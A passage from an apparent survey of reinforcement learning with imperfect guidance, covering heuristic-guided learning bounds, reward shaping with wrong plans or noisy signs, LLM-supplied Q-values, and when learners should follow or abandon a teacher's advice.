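HuRL was then tested with two heuristics: the values of the short-sighted policy and the values of a policy that moves at random. The random policy's values worked better, even though that policy earns less from the starting state. They rise and fall along the chain in much the same way as the optimal values, and HuRL found the best policy with them at a weight λ of 0.5 or less. With the short-sighted policy's values, HuRL chose badly at 0.5 and was certain to find the best policy only as λ approached 1.

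Adding the same constant to every state's heuristic value h doesn't affect learning, because the learner only compares states with each other. A heuristic can therefore be far too low by the same amount in every state and still guide the learner well. For the same reason, a policy that performs better isn't necessarily a better source of heuristic values.

Cheng and colleagues divide the final policy's shortfall into two parts. One part arises because the learner hasn't fully solved the altered task. The other, the bias, arises because the altered task may have a different best policy. The bias disappears at λ = 1 for any heuristic, and at every λ if h equals the optimal values up to a constant. If h is within ε of the optimal values after the best constant shift, then

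bias ≤ [ (1 − λγ)² / (1 − γ)² ] ε

With γ = 0.99, the multiplier is about 35 at λ = 0.95 and 10,000 at λ = 0. At λ = 0, an error of 0.1 therefore gives a bound of 1,000 in a task where no policy can earn more than 100.

They also describe "improvable" heuristics, which cause less bias. In every state, some action must give an immediate reward plus discounted h of the next state that is at least h(s), so looking one step ahead never lowers the estimate. The heuristic that trapped the robot between A and B fails this test because it gives A a value of 1, which no nearby reward or value supports. The values of any real policy pass, including those of the short-sighted policy in the chain. Passing the test rules out harmful overestimates, but a heuristic can still mislead by undervaluing the states along the best route.

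HuRL therefore raises λ during training, which is a form of annealing. Cheng and colleagues tested it on five simulated robot tasks, with 30 runs of each method. In a reaching task with sparse rewards, HuRL performed best, while the unguided learner and one with potential-based shaping struggled. HuRL also learned faster in the other four tasks, but the gain was minor in one, and HuRL may have settled on a worse policy in another.

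Potential-based shaping did worse than using no heuristic. Cheng and colleagues attribute this partly to the changed scale of the rewards, to which the learning algorithm is sensitive. So a guarantee about the best policy may not protect a learner from harm during learning, even when the heuristic is reasonable.

The comparison leaves out some possible sources of harm. Cheng and colleagues tuned the schedule for λ separately for each task and heuristic, and on a real robot those extra training runs could themselves cause harm. The scores also come from the learned policy without its exploration noise, so they don't measure any harm from exploration.

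### Q-learning with predicted values

A better learner would benefit from good guidance without the designer having to know in advance whether the guidance is good. *Can Q-Learning be Improved with Advice?* (Golowich and Moitra, 2021) proves how far this is possible when the learner starts with a prediction of every Q-value.

The main condition, called distillation, requires that in every state the prediction for the best action be at least as high as that action's true value. Predictions for other actions can be too high or too low. An approximate version allows a nearly best action to be used instead, and its value to be slightly underestimated.

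They show why the condition matters with a single state and A actions. The best action gives a reward of 1, and all the others give slightly less, 1 − Δ. If the prediction is 1 − Δ for every action, only the prediction for the best action is wrong, but the learner can't tell which action that is. Its regret must then be of order A/Δ, the same as without predictions. If the only wrong prediction is for an inferior action, the regret is roughly 1/Δ. With 100 actions, regret can therefore be about 100 times larger when the single error is in the prediction for the best action than when it is in the prediction for an inferior one.

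This differs from the advice of Cheng and colleagues, who recommend heuristics that don't overestimate, because the two methods use the heuristic differently. HuRL keeps rewarding visits to an overrated state as long as λ stays below 1. Golowich and Moitra's algorithm keeps upper and lower limits on each Q-value and revises the predictions as data arrives, so trying an overrated action eventually corrects its estimate. Underestimates along the best route are harmful in both methods.

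For a task with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, the regret bound they start from grows over T steps in proportion to

√(H⁵ · S · A · T)

ignoring logarithmic factors. When the predictions meet the distillation condition, the algorithm replaces S · A with the size of what they call the fooling set. This set contains inferior actions that the predictions rate at least as highly as the best action's true value, along with best actions that they overrate. With 1,000 states, 10 actions and 100 entries in the fooling set, the bound shrinks by a factor of √(10,000/100) = 10.

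A second version of the algorithm also handles arbitrary predictions. The designer sets how much the learner explores before relying on them, using a parameter κ between 0 and 1 (λ in the paper, but unrelated to HuRL's λ). For arbitrary predictions, the regret is at most about

√(T · S · A · H¹⁰ / κ)

For predictions that meet the condition, it is at most about

√(κ · S · A · T · H¹⁰) + √(F · T · H⁵)

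where F is the size of the fooling set. Reducing κ from 1 to 0.01 makes the first bound ten times larger and the first term of the second bound ten times smaller. The designer still has to decide how much to gamble on the predictions.

The bound for arbitrary predictions grows more slowly than T, so the average loss per step eventually approaches zero. But with rewards between 0 and 1, regret can never exceed T, so the bound is uninformative until it falls below T. For a tiny task with five states, two actions, ten steps per episode and κ = 0.1, that takes about a trillion steps, ignoring constants and logarithms. Golowich and Moitra did not try to minimize the dependence on H, so the algorithm may do much better than the bound suggests. Even so, the theorem guarantees little early in training, and it counts a crash only through its effect on reward.

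### Plans that include missing flags

*Overcoming incorrect knowledge in plan-based reward shaping* (Efthymiadis, Devlin and Kudenko, 2016) tests potential-based shaping with partly wrong plans. The learner moves through a maze of rooms, picks up flags and carries them to a goal, where it earns a reward of 100 per flag. A planning program supplies the plan, a list of steps such as entering a room and taking the flag in it. The shaping potential rises with each step the learner reaches.

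The wrong plans included one, two or three flags that did not exist. The learner used Sarsa, an algorithm similar to Q-learning that learns from the action it actually takes next. Efthymiadis and colleagues repeated each 50,000-episode experiment ten times.

The learner with a wrong plan performed below its best for all 50,000 episodes. The structure of the plans may explain this. One plan sends the learner to room C for a flag that isn't there before sending it to room A for a real one. Every later step assumes that the learner has the missing flag, so it can never reach those steps. If it leaves room C for the hall, it drops back a step in the plan and loses potential. In theory the wrong plan doesn't change the best policy, but 50,000 episodes weren't enough to find it.

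A second learner could revise its plan. It tracked how often it found each flag, and if the ratio of successes to failures fell below 0.3, it searched the room systematically. If the flag wasn't there, the learner deleted the flag and made a new plan. After a few hundred episodes, this learner performed as well as one with a correct plan. The search needed a simulator because the learner had to jump back to earlier positions, which a real robot can't do.

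Efthymiadis and colleagues measured reward and steps during training, so their results include some harm during learning, though the maze has no crashes to count. They did not run a learner without a plan, so the experiment doesn't show whether a wrong plan was worse than none. They cite a 2008 study by Grześ and Kudenko in which a wrong plan was sometimes worse.

### Bonuses with the wrong sign

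A heuristic can also be right most of the time and wrong at random. In *Navigating Errors*, Edmondson and Petrick (2025) studied this in Frozen Lake, a grid of ice with holes, and Point Maze, where the learner pushes a ball through a maze. Their heuristic rewarded a route around the edge, while an unguided learner tends to go diagonally, so they could see whether the learner was following the heuristic. They randomly reversed the sign of the shaping reward at rates from 0 to 50% and trained each algorithm 15 times at each rate.

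In Frozen Lake, Q-learning with a table took about twice as long to learn when 10% of the signs were wrong. As the error rate approached 40%, the table version became unlikely to find a good policy. DQN, a version of Q-learning with a neural network, became less stable with each increase in the error rate, but only one of its 60 runs at rates up to 30% failed to find a good policy within 10,000 episodes.

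Two other neural-network methods, PPO and SAC, learned Point Maze. PPO learned at about the same speed at rates up to 30%, while SAC was much slower at 30% and unreliable at 40%. In the paper's summary table, the limits for DQN and SAC are lower, and training already fails at rates just below 30%.

Edmondson and Petrick suggest that DQN and SAC did worse because they store past steps, including the wrong bonuses, and train on them repeatedly. PPO and tabular Q-learning use each step and then discard it. This explanation fits the results, but they did not test it by recalculating the stored bonuses.

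They conclude that common algorithms cope well with misleading heuristics up to an error rate of 30%. That is true only of errors that the learner can average out. If a fraction e of the signs are wrong, the average bonus is (1 − 2e) times the correct one. It is 80% of the correct bonus at an error rate of 10%, and 20% at a rate of 40%, so the average bonus has the correct sign at every rate below 50%. The learner can't average out the errors of a heuristic that is always wrong in the same few squares.

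The errors continued throughout training, so the study reports delays rather than recovery times. Edmondson and Petrick scored the learners in separate evaluation episodes. They did not count how often the learners fell into holes during training, although Frozen Lake is well suited to such a count.

### Extra reward that does not help

Adding a heuristic to the rewards may also not help. In *Heuristic-Guided Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Murari, Veronese and colleagues (2026) used Door Key, a task in which the learner has to pick up a key of the right colour, unlock a door and reach a goal. The heuristic was a set of learned rules that could be wrong. One learner received extra reward whenever it took an action the rules suggested. In mazes with four keys, where choosing the right key matters most, it did no better than the unguided learner.

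Murari and colleagues got better results by using the same rules to influence only the choice of actions, but in a delivery task, one of their two methods for doing this did worse than the extra reward. They reported only returns and didn't test any deliberately wrong rules.

### Values written by a language model

Language models are a convenient source of heuristics because they can turn a task description into numbers or code, but they can also make confident mistakes. In *Enhancing Q-Learning with Large Language Model Heuristics*, Wu (2024) asked GPT-4 to write a short program that lists a few states and actions with a suggested Q-value for each. The learner trains its value network to match these numbers, then continues with ordinary updates. A person can also describe a problem during training, which the language model turns into more Q-values.

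Wu's learner needed 269,000 steps to learn a simulated hopping task when given such values at the start, compared with 474,000 for the same algorithm without them. It was also the only one of five methods to learn a version of Mountain Car. The gain was smaller on other tasks, and a different unguided algorithm was faster on a humanoid task. GPT-4 supplied only two to four values per task.

Wu then tested wrong values on a task where the learner must swing a pendulum upright. The values favoured letting it hang motionless. Wu supplied them at the start, during training, after the learner had mastered the task, or every 10,000 steps. The learner returned to its earlier performance each time, while a learner with a wrong shaping reward did not.

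That comparison favours Wu's method because the shaping reward was not potential-based. It permanently changed the learner's objective, so there was no reason to expect the learner to recover. A wrong potential would have been a fairer comparison, since learners can overwrite it just as they can overwrite wrong values. Wu also chose the wrong values deliberately, so the test doesn't show how often a language model would make such a mistake.

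Wu describes the recovery as quick but does not say how many steps it took. The scores come from separate evaluation episodes, so the reward lost during training is also unknown. The proof that wrong values leave no lasting bias assumes that the learner stops receiving them before it converges, so it would not apply if a model kept supplying them throughout training.

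## What wrong advice from a teacher costs

Designers write most heuristics before training starts. A teacher responds to the learner's current state during training, so its advice can fit the situation better than a general rule. But teachers make mistakes too, and a learner that needs help usually has trouble noticing them.

### How advice reaches the learner

Either the learner or the teacher can initiate the advice, and in some methods both help decide when it is given. The advice is usually a single action, but García and Fernández also list methods in which it is a sequence of actions, a set of actions to choose from, or a reward for the learner's last action, which comes too late to prevent that action.

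The learner has to combine the advice with its own estimates. It can carry out the suggested action as if it had chosen it, add the teacher's scores to its Q-values, or average the two actions. Rosenstein and Barto proposed averaging for continuous actions, such as steering angles. Averaging can fail even when both actions are good. If the teacher would steer 20 degrees left around an obstacle and the learner 20 degrees right, the average steers straight into it.

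### Asking for help in a maze

*On integrating apprentice learning and reinforcement learning* (Clouse, 1996) introduced a method called "ask for help". When the learner asks, the teacher names the action it would take in that state. The learner takes that action, receives the reward and updates its values as usual.

Clouse used two strategies for deciding when to ask. With the uniform strategy, the learner asks on a fixed percentage of steps, spread over the whole of training. With the uncertainty strategy, it asks when its Q-values for the available actions are close together:

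max Q(s, ·) − min Q(s, ·) < threshold

García and Fernández point out that in a maze the true Q-values of different actions are similar, because a learner that takes a wrong turn can usually step back. Similar estimates therefore don't always mean that the learner doesn't know which action to choose. Suppose the exit gives a reward of 1 and the discount factor is 0.99. From a square 20 steps away, the right move is worth 0.826, while a move in the opposite direction adds two steps and is worth 0.810. The difference is under 0.02 everywhere in such a maze, so a learner that asks for help whenever its estimates differ by less than 0.02 would ask in every square, even with a perfect table.

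The rule can also miss cases where the learner should ask for help. A learner that has reached the exit once from some square may have a value of 0.5 for the move it made and 0 for the others. It would not ask for help there, although it has tried only one action.

The gap between Q-values measures how much the choice of action seems to matter, which is different from how much the learner knows. Other researchers have used a large gap to identify important states, where they think advice should be given. *Interactive Teaching Strategies for Agent Training* (Amir, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) compared two Pac-Man learners, one that asked for advice when the gap was small and one that asked when it was large. Both learned faster than a learner without advice, and there was no significant difference between them. This suggests that the learner's own gap is not a reliable sign of when it needs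 help.

The best rule in that comparison used the teacher's Q-values instead. The teacher stepped in only when the gap in its own Q-values was large and the learner was about to choose a different action. After 200 episodes, learners advised this way scored about 3,056 points, against 2,688 with the next best rule. The drawback, according to Amir and colleagues, is that the teacher has to watch constantly. The rule came from *Teaching on a Budget*, in which Torrey and Taylor found that the same amount of advice can have different effects depending on when the teacher gives it.

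A learner can also judge its own ignorance by counting visits. In *Simultaneously Learning and Advising in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), da Silva, Glatt and Costa had learners ask with probability

P(ask) = (1 + υ)^(−√n)

where n is the number of earlier visits to the state and υ is a scaling constant. With υ = 1, the learner always asks on its first visit, asks a quarter of the time after four visits, and almost never asks after a hundred. The authors call this a very coarse measure, since a learner can visit a state often and still learn little about it. They also report Clouse's conclusion that too much advice may hamper the learner.

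Bad advice does little harm in mazes. In *Towards Student/Teacher Learning in Sequential Decision Tasks*, Torrey and Taylor (2012) trained teachers for only 20 episodes in Clouse's 20-by-20 maze, so the teachers had limited expertise. Their students still learned faster than learners without a teacher. The paper notes that the maze "lacks critical decision points", so a teacher there can be less careful about when it gives advice. The uncertainty strategy fails in mazes for the same reason.

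### Bad teachers and the price in experience

Zhan, Bou Ammar and Taylor (2016), in *Theoretically-Grounded Policy Advice from Multiple Teachers in Reinforcement Learning Settings*, bound the harm a bad teacher can do. Their learner can have one or more teachers. The first time it reaches a state, it asks all of them for advice and stores the most commonly recommended action.

Majority voting helps only if the teachers are right more often than wrong. With two actions and three teachers who err independently, the vote is right 78% of the time if each teacher is right 70% of the time, but only 35% if each is right 40% of the time. The learner stores the result of each vote, so after a wrong vote it gets the same wrong advice each time it returns to that state.

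Training proceeds in rounds. In each round, the learner follows the stored advice with probability β and its own policy otherwise, and β should shrink from one round to the next. Its own policy comes from an algorithm called REGAL.C, which estimates from past steps where each action leads and then plans using the most favourable model that fits the data. With high probability, the regret over T steps is at most proportional to

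(1 − β + ρβ) · H · S · √(A · T)

ignoring logarithms. S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and H limits how much the starting state can matter in the long run. The quality of the teacher enters through ρ, the regret from following the teacher divided by the regret of learning alone. An optimal teacher has a ρ of 0.

Because the bound grows with the square root of T, doubling the bound means the learner needs four times as much experience to guarantee the same average loss per step.

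| Teacher's regret compared with learning alone (ρ) | Regret bound compared with learning alone | Experience needed for the same guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 times | 0.25 times |
| 1 | 1 times | 1 times |
| 3 | 2 times | 4 times |
| 10 | 5.5 times | 30 times |

Zhan and colleagues conclude that a learner with bad teachers can still reach optimal behaviour but needs more experience to do so. This result requires a task with finitely many states and actions, in which the learner can get from any state to any other, apart from states that it eventually leaves for good under every policy. These conditions exclude irreversible damage, such as a robot breaking beyond repair, which is partly why bad advice in this theory only slows learning and reduces reward.

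The bound also understates the harm from bad teachers, because it takes β to be the smallest weight used in any round, and a bad teacher does most harm when the weight is largest. In the experiments, β fell from 0.5 to about 0.001. For a teacher with a ρ of 10, the smallest weight raises the bound by only 1%, while the largest multiplies it by 5.5. The larger figure is the safer guide to the early rounds, when β is largest.

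Zhan and colleagues tested the method on a combination-lock task, a grid with four rooms and a puzzle game with movable blocks. They used ten teachers and averaged the results over ten trials. With optimal teachers, the learner matched the optimal policy from the start. With teachers that suggested random actions, or the actions with the lowest Q-values, the learner did worse during training than REGAL.C without advice, but still learned to behave optimally. A competing method that could only choose among the teachers' policies learned nothing when all of them were very poor.

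### When a good teacher holds the learner back

Negative transfer means that outside knowledge leaves a learner worse off than it would have been without that knowledge. Zhan and colleagues define it as ρ > 1, where ρ compares the teacher with the learner, so ρ can rise above 1 even if the teacher gets no worse.

Suppose a teacher loses 0.1 per step compared with the optimal policy, and a learner on its own would have a total regret of 10√T after T steps. After 100 steps the teacher's regret is 10 and the learner's is 100, so ρ is 0.1 and the advice is very useful. After 10,000 steps both have a regret of 1,000. After a million steps the teacher's regret is 100,000 and the learner's is 10,000, so ρ is 10. Any fixed teacher will eventually hold back a learner that can surpass it, unless the learner stops following the advice.

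Zhan and colleagues derive a condition for negative transfer from a teacher trained on a different task. Given enough data, the teacher's advice does harm if the reward it loses by moving to the new task is greater than the difference between its reward in the old task and the learner's reward in the new one. Suppose the teacher earned 90 in the old task and earns 60 in the new one, while the learner earns 70. The loss is 30 and the difference is 20, so the advice does harm. The teacher's old reward cancels out of this comparison, so the condition is that the teacher earns less than the learner in the new task. Checking this usually requires running the teacher's policy in the new task, which Zhan and colleagues say is expensive. If the teacher is bad, the test could also cause some of the harm it is meant to prevent.

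In *Student/Teacher Advising through Reward Augmentation* (Reid, 2020), a teacher's advice ended up holding a learner back. The learner was a hunter chasing randomly moving prey on a grid, and the teacher had already played 20,000 episodes. Whenever the learner departed from the teacher's preferred action, it lost 10 points, ten times the normal penalty for a step. It improved much faster than plain Q-learning at first, but levelled off after a couple of thousand episodes and ended up worse. Reid thinks the penalties probably continued to punish changes that were improvements.

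When the teacher punished only the action it considered worst, the learner gained less early on but did better in the long run. Punishing only that action leaves the learner room to improve on the teacher. But Reid's punishments changed the reward itself, so the learner could not overcome their effect by learning more accurate values.

### Advice that the learner cannot ignore

In *Directed Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice*, Plisnier, Steckelmacher and colleagues (2018) argue that Q-learning and Sarsa can't always discover which advice is bad and ignore it, even when the teacher influences only the choice of actions. They compare these methods with policy gradient, which stores the probability of each action directly instead of deriving it from Q-values, and raises the probability of actions that led to high returns.

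In the first case, the learner must obey the teacher's advice. In state 1, the learner can take a reward of 1 and stop, or move on to state 2. In state 2, one action gives 10 and the other gives −10, but the teacher always forces the bad one. The learner should therefore stop in state 1.

Q-learning values state 2 by its best action, so it estimates 10 for moving on, but it loses 10 each time it does so and never learns to stop. Sarsa values state 2 by the forced action, so it estimates −10 for moving on and learns to stop. Policy gradient also learns to stop, because it uses the returns the learner actually received.

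Q-learning fails here only if its table already contains the value 10, for example because the learner tried the good action before the teacher arrived. If the table started at zero and the teacher forced the bad action from the beginning, Q-learning would estimate the value of moving on as 0 and correctly take the reward of 1.

In the second case, the teacher gives softer advice by assigning each action a probability. The learner multiplies its own probabilities by the teacher's and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose there is one state with two actions, a right one with a reward of 1 and a wrong one with a reward of 0. The learner knows this but explores with ε = 0.1, so on its own it would choose the right action 95% of the time. The teacher strongly favours the wrong action.

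| | Right action | Wrong action |
|---|---|---|
| Learner's probability | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Teacher's probability | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Product | 0.0095 | 0.0495 |
| Probability after rescaling | 16% | 84% |

The learner chooses the wrong action 84% of the time, even though its Q-values are correct. Sarsa does no better than Q-learning here. Even if the learner's own probability of choosing the wrong action were only 0.1%, the combined probability would be about 9%.

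If the teacher gives the wrong action a probability of 0.99, a learner that starts at 50/50 would at first take that action 99% of the time. Policy gradient can eventually correct this, because the learner's own probability of the wrong action can fall to zero, and zero multiplied by 0.99 is still zero. But the learner has to bring that probability below 1% before the combined policy favours the right action, and the argument gives no limit on how long this takes.

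Q-learning and Sarsa could also stop following the wrong advice if the designer gradually reduced ε to zero, because the learner's probability of taking the wrong action would then fall to zero. The difference therefore comes from whether the learner keeps exploring at random. No method can stop following the advice if the teacher gives the right action a probability of exactly zero.

Advice causes a different problem for ordinary policy gradient, which assumes that the learner's actions come from its own policy. Plisnier and colleagues found that even PPO, a more robust version, diverged when a teacher occasionally overrode it. Their method avoids this by feeding the advice into the policy network, so the learner trains on the same combined probabilities it uses to choose actions. In a simulated five-room building, about 1,000 pieces of advice over 1,000 episodes helped this learner from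 early in training. The reported comparisons vary the amount and type of help but not how often it is wrong, so the case for ignoring bad advice rests mainly on the argument above.

### How often advice can be wrong

*Improving interactive reinforcement learning* (Cruz, Magg and colleagues, 2019) tested how accurate advice must be in a task where one bad action can end an episode in failure. A simulated robot has to wipe both sides of a table with a sponge and move a cup out of the way. It receives a reward of 1 for finishing, −1 for a mistake that ends the episode, such as trying to pick up the cup while holding the sponge, and −0.01 for any other step. The results are averages over 100 learners trained with Sarsa.

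The teacher gave advice with a probability of 0.25, and the researchers varied its consistency, meaning how often the advice was right. With perfect consistency, learners collected much more reward than unadvised ones. At 95%, they did about as well as with perfect advice. At 80%, they did about as well as with no advice, and at 75% there was no significant gain either.

The results may be so sensitive to the teacher's accuracy because the chance of following wrong advice accumulates over an episode. If the teacher advises on a quarter of the steps and is right 75% of the time, about 6% of steps bring wrong advice. A learner that always follows advice would then follow at least one wrong suggestion in 72% of 20-step episodes. If the teacher is right 95% of the time, this falls to 22%. Cruz and colleagues note that wrong advice often led directly to a failure, though they report reward rather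 than a count of failures.

The experiments also included less obedient learners, where obedience is the probability that a learner follows the advice it receives. Learners that followed only a quarter of the advice did much better than fully obedient ones when the advice was often wrong. When the advice was always right, learners with 25% obedience still earned much higher rewards than those learning alone.

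Lowering obedience is a crude remedy because the learner ignores good and bad advice equally often. It limits the harm from a bad teacher but also reduces the benefit of a good one. Cruz and colleagues suggest that future work adjust obedience to what the learner knows about each state.

In a later experiment, *Conservative Bias in Multi-Teacher Learning* (Mesto and Cruz, 2025) trained Q-learners on a grid where the goal moved every ten episodes. The learner consulted a teacher trained for the current goal. The teacher's errors were harsher in this experiment, because whenever its advice was wrong, it suggested the worst available action.

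| How often advice was available and how often it was right | Average reward | Episodes that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher | −15.83 | 18.1% |
| Both 20% | −14.85 | 18.1% |
| Both 60% | 0.45 | 52.3% |
| Both 100% | 9.23 | 85.0% |

Mesto and Cruz conclude that both availability and accuracy must be at least 60%. The figure for accuracy probably reflects the kind of error they chose. On an open grid, the best move usually takes the learner one square closer to the goal and the worst takes it one square further away, so a learner that follows advice on every step makes progress only if the advice is right more than half the time. They tested 40% and 60%, so 60% was the first level above this break-even point. If wrong advice had meant a random move instead of the worst one, a much less accurate teacher might still have helped.

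### A preference for low-reward teachers

Mesto and Cruz also ran an experiment in which the goal stayed in place and the learner chose among five teachers. The teachers had trained with different rewards for reaching the goal and different penalties for each step. Over 1,250 runs, learners chose the teacher with the lowest goal reward, 5 points, in 93.16% of interactions and the teacher with a goal reward of 100 points in 1.49%.

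The paper interprets this as a preference for caution and consistency. But the learner always chose the teacher with the highest total reward so far. This rule doesn't measure variability, and it can lock in an early winner because a teacher that isn't chosen can't catch up. The result therefore reflects the selection rule more than Q-learning.

The teachers' rewards also fit poorly with the suggestion that small step penalties gave the cautious teacher an advantage early on, when the learner often failed. Learners seldom chose another teacher that had both a smaller step penalty (0.01 instead of 0.05) and a larger goal reward (10 instead of 5). The teachers also differed in where they started training and how much they explored, which could have affected the quality of their advice.

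The learners also weren't necessarily giving up any reward. All five teachers had trained to reach the same goal, and every scheme gave a reward at the goal and a penalty for each step, so the best policy under each is to take a shortest path. A teacher trained with a reward of 100 therefore doesn't have better advice than one trained with 5. A learner choosing among teachers should compare how well it performs after following each one.

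### Good advice that the learner cannot follow up

A teacher can also do harm by recommending its own best action. That action's Q-value is the expected return if the teacher's policy is followed afterwards, but a learner that receives only occasional advice soon returns to its own policy. Fachantidis, Taylor and Vlahavas (2017), in *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents*, point out that the mismatch is greatest early in training, when the learner needs the most help.

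Suppose a robot can reach its dock by a road, for a total reward of 6, or along a ledge, for a total reward of 10. The ledge takes four steps, each with one right and one wrong move, and any wrong move sends the robot over the edge for a total reward of −10. An expert teacher never makes a wrong move, so it correctly values the ledge at 10 for itself and recommends it. A beginner that takes the ledge on this advice and then moves at random gets across one time in 16, and its expected reward is −8.75. The ledge is better than the road only if the learner picks the right move at least about 95% of the time at each step.

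Fachantidis and colleagues had six Pac-Man teachers advise learners on every fourth step, up to 1,000 times, and ran 30 trials for each pairing. The teacher that scored worst when playing alone, with about 2,493 points against 3,634 for the best, still improved every type of learner. It had trained to maximise average reward per step rather than a discounted return. In some other pairings, advice made the learner perform worse (negative transfer), including one in which teacher and learner both used a low discount factor of 0.2.

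Teachers with steadier scores tended to give better advice. In a separate test with 30 teachers, the variability of a teacher's scores, relative to the teacher's average score, had a correlation of −0.3 with its students' scores. The correlation is statistically significant but weak, so steadiness alone would be a poor basis for choosing a teacher.

Advice can also fail when the learner reaches states that the teacher hardly knows. In the table-cleaning task, Cruz and colleagues compared a specialist teacher, which had nearly always used the shorter of two routes, with one that had practised both. The specialist received more reward during its own training, averaging 0.11 per episode against −0.004. But learners advised by the other teacher learned faster and collected more reward, because it could give useful advice on either route.

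## Deciding when to stop following a teacher

A learner that stops following its teacher too early has to discover by trial and error what the teacher could have shown it, but if it follows for too long, it keeps repeating the teacher's mistakes.

In the previous section's example, a teacher that loses 0.1 per step and a learner with a regret of 10√T after T steps both cost 1,000 over 10,000 steps. Now suppose the learner follows the teacher for the first τ steps and learns as much from them as it would from its own. The total cost is then

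0.1τ + 10√10,000 − 10√τ

This is lowest, at 750, when τ is 2,500. Leaving after 100 steps gives 910, and leaving after 8,000 gives 906. A designer rarely knows these figures in advance, so most methods rely on a sign during training that it is time to leave.

### Fixed schedules

The simplest approach sets the schedule before training, without using such signs. Affinita, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared three schedules in *Adaptive Expert Guidance for Efficient On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*. At regular intervals, a random draw decided whether the teacher or the learner would act. The teacher's chance of being picked fell linearly from 100% to zero over the first 1, 2.5 or 5 million steps of a 20-million-step run. The table gives the learner's final score in two mazes when it acted alone.

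| Maze | Teacher's own score | 1 million steps | 2.5 million steps | 5 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rooms with locked doors | 0.83 | 0.00 | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| Lava crossing | 0.15 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.45 |

The good teacher in the first maze was worth following for longer. With the poor teacher in the second maze, the longest schedule gave the worst result, although the differences in that maze are modest and each figure averages only five runs. All the learners used PPO, a policy gradient method, which scored 0.00 and 0.06 in these mazes without a teacher.

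A fixed schedule can also be far worse than no teacher. In a task where a simulated humanoid has to stand up, PPO without a teacher reached 936 points and the teacher scored 273, but all three schedules ended at about 35. The reason is unclear.

### Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning

*Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning* (JSRL; Uchendu, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) hands control from the teacher to the learner as the learner improves. In each episode, the teacher acts for the first h steps and the learner acts for the rest. At the start of training, h covers the whole episode. It shrinks whenever the pair's test score reaches a threshold, until the learner plays the entire episode. The learner therefore learns the task backwards, starting near the goal.

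This helps a great deal in the combination lock described earlier, where random choices find the ten right actions about once in a million episodes. If a perfect teacher plays the first nine, the learner only has to find the tenth, which takes about four tries. The teacher then plays only the first eight, and so on, until the learner has found the whole path in about 40 episodes.

Uchendu and colleagues prove that a simplified version of JSRL needs an amount of experience that grows polynomially with the length of the episode, where random exploration can need exponentially more. The teacher has to visit the states that the best policy visits, though it may choose badly once it gets there. Their bound depends on C, the largest ratio between how often the best policy and the teacher visit a state at a given step. For a table with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, the remaining loss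 after T samples is at most proportional to

C · H^(5/2) · √S · A / √T

A teacher that picks the right action 80% of the time is still on the lock's path after ten steps in 11% of episodes. C is then about 9, and because the bound shrinks as 1/√T, the learner needs about 87 times as much experience to get the same guarantee as with a perfect teacher. If the teacher always picks the wrong action at the third step, C is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee.

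Performance fell when Uchendu and colleagues copied the teacher's policy into a learner and trained it from there. The learner also needed a value network, which they started from scratch. The untrained value network gave the policy bad feedback, and the learner forgot what it had copied.

JSRL's abrupt changes in h can cause a similar problem for PPO, which is on-policy, meaning it learns only from its current policy's actions. Each time h drops, the learner starts from states it may never have seen. *Rocket Landing Control with Random Annealing Jump Start Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) argues that this can make PPO forget what it has learned. A variant of JSRL avoids the jumps by drawing h at random from the same range throughout training, but the learner then seldom practises the whole task.

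Jiang and colleagues combine the two. They draw the handover point h at random between zero and an upper limit, and lower the limit slightly whenever the success rate is above a threshold. If the limit drops from 100 to 90 steps, 90% of the earlier handover points remain in range. Their teacher was a conventional controller that successfully landed a simulated rocket only 8% of the time, mostly because it handled disturbances such as wind poorly. After training, the learner succeeded 97% of the time.

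These methods withdraw the teacher only after success. This works if the teacher is merely mediocre. But if the teacher steers the learner into dead ends, the two may never reach a fixed success threshold, so the worst teachers would be kept the longest.

### Learning how much control to give the teacher

Affinita and colleagues' main method compares the teacher with the learner directly. It divides each episode into blocks of k steps, 100 in most of their tasks. At the start of each block, it assigns the whole block to the teacher with probability λ, which they call the expert share (unrelated to HuRL's λ). This share starts at 0.5 and cannot exceed 0.7, so the learner always gets some practice.

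After each block, the program calculates an advantage:

Â = R + γᵏV(s′) − V(s)

R is the discounted reward collected in the block, and V(s) and V(s′) are the estimated values of the states at its start and end. A positive advantage means that the block went better than expected. The effect of λ on the total return J is then

∂J/∂λ = Σ γ^(kj) E[ a_teacher(sⱼ) − a_learner(sⱼ) ], summed over blocks j

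Here a_teacher(sⱼ) is the average advantage of a block that starts in state sⱼ with the teacher in control, and a_learner(sⱼ) is the same for the learner. If the teacher's blocks average +2 and the learner's average −1, the difference is 3 and λ rises. Once the learner's blocks do better, the difference is negative and λ falls. The comparison is fair because the random draw ignores the state, so the teacher and learner start their blocks from the same mix of states.

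The blocks have to be fairly long because the outcome of a single action depends mostly on the actions that follow it. With one-step blocks, the advantages gave almost no information about which policy was better. Longer blocks give a clearer comparison, but there are fewer of them in the same amount of experience. In these tasks, the best lengths were between about 75 and 300 steps.

The comparison alone doesn't remove the teacher. When the learner has caught up, the difference is zero and λ stays where it is, so the learner may never act alone or get the chance to do better. Affinita and colleagues therefore charge a price for using the teacher:

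change in λ ∝ ∂J/∂λ − cσ

σ is the standard deviation of the block advantages, and c is set to 0.3. The teacher now has to be clearly better to keep its share. If σ is 10, for example, its discounted lead over all blocks must exceed 3.

The experiments compared several values of c, the penalty for using the teacher, on 25 control tasks. With no penalty, the learner was still using the teacher at the end of training on 13 tasks, which held it to about the teacher's level. The learner stopped using the teacher after an average of 17.4 million steps with no penalty and 0.6 million with c at 3. Returns were highest with c at 0.3, because a higher penalty removed the teacher before it had helped enough.

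The last part of the method is imitation. The usual policy gradient update uses only the learner's own blocks and makes actions more or less likely depending on the advantage. In the teacher's blocks, the learner makes each of the teacher's actions more likely by a fixed weight, however badly the block went, so it copies mistakes too for as long as λ is above zero. Without imitation, the learner made almost no progress on three humanoid tasks. When the imitation weight was ten times the usual value, the learner stayed near the teacher's level in a task that involves spinning an object with a finger.

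### Results on 34 tasks

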